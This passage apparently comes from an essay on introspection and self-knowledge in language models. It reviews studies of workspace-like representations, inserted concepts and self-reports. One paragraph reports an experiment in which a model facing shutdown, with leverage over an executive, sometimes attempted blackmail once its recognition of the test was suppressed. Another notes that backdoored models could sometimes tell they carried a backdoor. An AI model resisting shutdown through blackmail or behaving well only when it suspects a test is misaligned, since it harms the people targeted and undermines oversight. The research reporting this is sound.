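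Gurnee and colleagues tested for all-or-nothing entry by blending the inputs for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations reflected each country roughly in proportion to its share of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they matched one country or the other, and a small change in the blend could switch them. This resembles the ignition that workspace theorists look for in brains, although it is unclear whether ideas compete for entry in the same way.

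Anthropic also invited outside researchers to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long separate three claims. The weakest, for which they find strong evidence, is that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning. The second, stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, in which the current contents influence what enters next and shared mechanisms carry the contents to the rest of the model. The strongest is that the stream also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them, as in traditional global workspace theory.

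They are not convinced that the J-space is a single stream. The lens selects patterns by their effect on later words, so it should tend to find influential ones. But those patterns could affect later words through unrelated mechanisms, some used for arithmetic and others for creative writing. The lens also finds only concepts whose name is a single token. A model could have one representation for "sheepdog" that the lens would miss or split into pieces.

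The weakest claim is nearly enough for conscious knowledge, provided that the model can use the same information for several purposes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing one country, month, animal or number with another in the model's J-space and asking four different questions about each. When the change from "France" to "China" succeeded, the model answered with China's capital, language and continent. The expected answer was the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. The method worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original word was hardly present in the J-space, so they may reflect a limit of the lens or information that the model uses outside the J-space.

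Nearly all these results come from Anthropic's study of its own models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another invited commentator, replicated some of them on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. Neither effort fully replicates the experiments on reasoning and access.

### Habits that the training never named

A model may also know things about itself that nobody has told it. Jan Betley and colleagues tested this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of always choosing the riskier of two options. The examples never described the choices as risky. When they asked the model to describe itself, it used words such as "bold" and rated its willingness to take risks higher than the original GPT-4o rated its own. A model trained to make safe choices described itself as cautious.

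The researchers also asked the trained models to reply in one language if they liked risk and in another if they didn't. The models tended to choose the right language, even though nobody had trained them to connect risk with language. They could therefore combine information about their own habit with a new instruction.

Other models learned to write computer code with security flaws, and they reported that their code was insecure. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. These models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent, but they usually couldn't name the trigger.

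It is less clear that the models learned these facts by observing anything in themselves. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Atticus Wang and colleagues found that training of this kind often has much the same effect as adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations. If the pattern represents risk in general, it could make a model both choose gambles and describe itself as "bold". The pattern would then cause both the habit and the report, and the report would be accurate even though neither had caused the other.

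Even if the models in Betley's study do observe their habits, this is not quite self-conscious knowledge. "I take risks" describes how a model behaves, and knowing it is closer to a driver's knowing that she tends to turn left at a certain junction. Self-conscious knowledge would be about what the model has in mind, as in "I am thinking about risk."

### Concepts that an experimenter inserts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether models can detect a pattern added to their own activations. He recorded the pattern that a word such as "bread" produces and added it to the activations while the model worked on a different text. He told the model that he might have inserted a thought and asked whether it noticed one. The text contained no clue to the word, so the model couldn't find the answer by reading.

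When Lindsey inserted a concept at the most suitable layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, the best-performing model, detected and named it in about 20% of trials. A trial counted only if the model said it had noticed something before it wrote any related word, since otherwise it could have inferred the insertion from its own answer. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, the model never claimed to notice a concept. Inserting a concept also didn't simply make the model say "yes" to everything, which Lindsey checked by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

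A detection by this model is therefore much more informative than a failure to detect anything. Suppose an experimenter inserts a concept on half the trials, and the model detects 20% of the inserted concepts and never gives a false alarm. Its reports of a concept are then always correct, but when it reports nothing, there is still a 44% chance that the experimenter inserted one. A model that reasoned "if someone had inserted a thought, I would have noticed" would make the same mistake as the robot that trusts a disconnected battery sensor.

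False alarms varied between models. Those trained only to predict text, without further training as an assistant, raised many and did not reliably detect insertions. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reproduced the 20% success rate in a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B. But that model did badly when it had to pick the concept from a list, or when the question about whether there was a concept was worded differently. It was better at judging how strong the insertion was, with up to 70% accuracy when chance was 25%. It may have detected a disturbance more reliably than it could identify the content.

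Lindsey also ran roughly the reverse of a choice blindness experiment. He put an unsuitable word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word a mistake. When he also inserted the matching concept into the model's earlier activations, it more often accepted the word and gave a reason for it. This suggests that the model compared the word with a trace of what it had been about to say, as a robot might consult its journal, although an experimenter could falsify the trace.

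Gurnee and colleagues repeated the insertion test with J-space patterns, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the inserted concept in more than half of the trials at the insertion strength that worked best. They had started the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected something, so the test measures whether the model can identify a concept, but not how often it claims to detect one when none was inserted. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. When Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1% of heads that seemed best at relaying J-space patterns, the success rate fell from 54% to 9%, whereas disabling random heads in the same layers didn't reduce it.

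These experiments are the best evidence that language models have some self-conscious knowledge, because the models' reports are about the contents of their own activations and depend on those contents. The ability is narrow, and most of the evidence concerns unnatural events that researchers caused. The evidence would be stronger if a model could use what it had detected for a new purpose, such as postponing a calculation because an unrelated thought was interfering with it.

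### Access that an outsider would lack

A model's correct report about itself is better evidence of self-knowledge if another observer with the same evidence couldn't have made it. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character it would write, and a different model to predict the same properties from examples of the first model's answers. Llama 3 70B was right about itself 48.5% of the time, whereas GPT-4o was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself tended to change too.

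A model could do this by silently working out what it would answer and then examining the result. It would need access to that result but not to any general facts about itself. The method worked for short, simple answers and failed for longer ones. In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues extended the idea by training models to have new preferences, such as how much weight to put on the ceiling height or the price of a flat. The models could report these weights with some accuracy, and training them to report some preferences made them better at reporting others.

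Siyuan Song and colleagues found no evidence that language models have special access to their own knowledge of language in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. For pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", they calculated which sentence each model gave a higher probability to, and separately asked it which was better. The answers were often correct, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The models seemed to answer from a knowledge of English that they shared, without using their own probabilities.

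These results can all be correct, because they concern different information. A model could have access to a concept such as "spider" but not to the scores it gives to words. Similarly, people can say which sentence sounds wrong but can't report the probabilities their brains assign to sentences. The models in Song's study also hadn't been trained to describe themselves, unlike Binder's.

Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan argued in 2025 that a language model's report about itself should count as introspection when it accurately describes an internal state and that state helps cause the report. They considered two examples from Google's Gemini models. In the first, the model described how it had written a poem. Its account resembled what a human poet might say, and they found no reason to think it described what had happened inside the model. In the second, the model judged from its own writing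 whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, was high or low. They accepted this as a minimal case of introspection.

Song and colleagues replied that a reader of the same text could make the same inference equally well. They proposed that a self-report should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method that is available to an outsider and takes no more computation. Their standard is useful for finding out whether a model has special access to itself, but it is too strict a test for self-conscious knowledge, which an actor may reach by inference. The temperature example still doesn't show self-conscious knowledge, because temperature is a setting of the machinery, like the charge in the robot's battery.

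### Saying "I don't know"

A model can seem to know when it lacks an answer without observing anything about its own knowledge. In *From Imitation to Introspection*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on abilities that included "known knowns" and "known unknowns". They counted a fact as a known known if the model answered correctly and consistently when the wording changed, a standard that a pocket calculator could meet for sums. They counted a question as a known unknown if the model chose a cautious response, which scores lower than a right answer but higher than a wrong one. A model could learn to be cautious about certain kinds of question, as a monkey can learn to skip borderline screens, without knowing what it knows.

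*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. By default, a group of features promoted the response that the model couldn't answer. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activated other features that suppressed this response. An invented name, Michael Batkin, didn't suppress it, and the model responded that it didn't know his sport. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

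The mechanism can also fail without interference. If the model recognises a person's name but knows little about them, familiarity may suppress the cautious response and lead the model to invent an answer. Like the gatekeeper Carruthers proposed for monkeys, this mechanism doesn't require thought about one's own knowledge. If familiarity only suppresses the cautious response, it counts as a bid rather than a reason.

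Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens and found signs of a richer kind of self-monitoring. They told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The bridge appeared in the J-space anyway, as did the word "damn" on 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" on 93%. In the version without training as an assistant, these figures were 30% and 17%. When the researchers instead told the model to think about the bridge, neither "damn" nor the "fail" words appeared.

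The model might be registering that it has failed to suppress the thought. But the thought intruded on nearly every trial, so the experiment couldn't compare failures with successes, and the instruction alone may have prompted the words. The lens also lists separate words without showing how they fit together. "Bridge" and "damn" would appear whether the model represented "I have thought about the bridge again" or only the bridge and a vague sense of something going wrong. In Dienes and Perner's terms, the readout shows properties but not whom the model attributes them to.

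### Whether models repeat human writing

Imitation probably explains many self-reports. It accounts for the schoolbook description of adding 36 and 59 and for Gemini's account of its poem, because both are what people would usually write. But it would be a mistake to reject a report merely because its words came from people. A child also learns from others to say "I'm nervous", and her report can still be accurate if she says it because she is nervous.

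Gurnee and colleagues describe a case that shows how imitation and access can occur together. When they hadn't inserted a thought but made the model claim that it had detected one, its most likely answer for what the thought was about was "elephant". This answer presumably comes from human writing, in which elephants are a common example of what people can't stop thinking about. But the lens showed that "elephant" was already in the J-space while the model read the question. The model may have thought of an elephant because people write about them, and then correctly reported that thought.

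The objection is harder to answer for descriptions of experience. When the researchers asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the top words in the J-space at 58% of the places they checked, and "feeling" at 17%. Suppressing part of the J-space made the narration much more mechanical, but it had the same effect when the models described a person opening a letter from a long-lost friend. The J-space evidently helps models write about anyone's experience, so the effect on their narration doesn't show that they were describing something real. A novelist, similarly, needs her conscious knowledge to describe a character's grief but doesn't need to feel grief herself.

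Imitation is a much less plausible explanation for a model's reports of inserted concepts. A model can learn from human writing how people talk about intrusive thoughts, but not that this particular thought is about bread. To test whether a report comes from imitation or from observing the internal state, a researcher has to change the state while keeping the text the same, and check whether the report changes too. If the report would have been the same anyway, it gives no evidence that the model observed the state.

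### What decides in a model or an agent

At each step, a model gives every possible token a score, and a separate procedure, the sampler, picks one. If the only likely tokens are "A" with a score of 2 and "B" with a score of 1, the standard formula gives A a probability of about 73% and B about 27%. The sampler may then draw B at random. The model can then read B in the text it has written, but it has no access to the draw.

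Many parts of the model add to these scores, so their contributions at this point are bids. Reasons can affect the scores earlier. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told the model that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to choose again. Before the model answered, its J-space contained words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers swapped these words, the model's choice reversed in both cases. This shows that information about the strategy helped determine the choice, not just a preference for the letter A.

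A choice can also affect many tokens. When the model had to rhyme with "The soldier marched into the night", the J-space contained "fight" before the second line began. After the researchers replaced it with "light", the model changed the last word and also wrote "morning" before it instead of "coming". The sampler still picked one token at a time, but the planned rhyme influenced several of its picks.

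In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 trials, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then suppressed J-space patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". With these patterns suppressed, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of trials and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognizing the test seems to have been one of its reasons for behaving well, but not the only one, since it still refused in most trials, often saying that blackmail is wrong.

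An agent program gives a model a task, carries out the actions the model writes down, such as searching a folder or sending a message, and adds the results to the text the model reads. It may also contain fixed rules, such as one that blocks the deletion of files. If this rule blocks the model's command to delete a folder, the agent's behavior depends on the rule as well as the model. The rule acts like the charger circuit. If the program records why it blocked the command, the model can use this as a reason to ask for permission. If it blocks the command silently, the model may keep trying.

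Agents can also store notes in a file. Dehaene and Naccache point out that a conversation leaves no lasting memory of its events, because it doesn't change a model's long-term connections. A file can partly replace that memory. A note such as "I couldn't find the customer's address yesterday" is close to the journal that McCarthy wanted for robots, and the agent can reason with it in a later session. But the agent can observe only what the note contains, and if the model wrote a false account of how it had searched, it will later read that account as fact.

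Some programs run several copies of a model, each with its own text. These programs are as hard to classify as the robot with separate planners for its wheels and its arm. One copy may know that a customer has cancelled an order while another is still arranging the delivery. Both have the same weights, but the cancellation isn't in the second copy's text or activations, so that copy can't use it as a reason until it receives the message.
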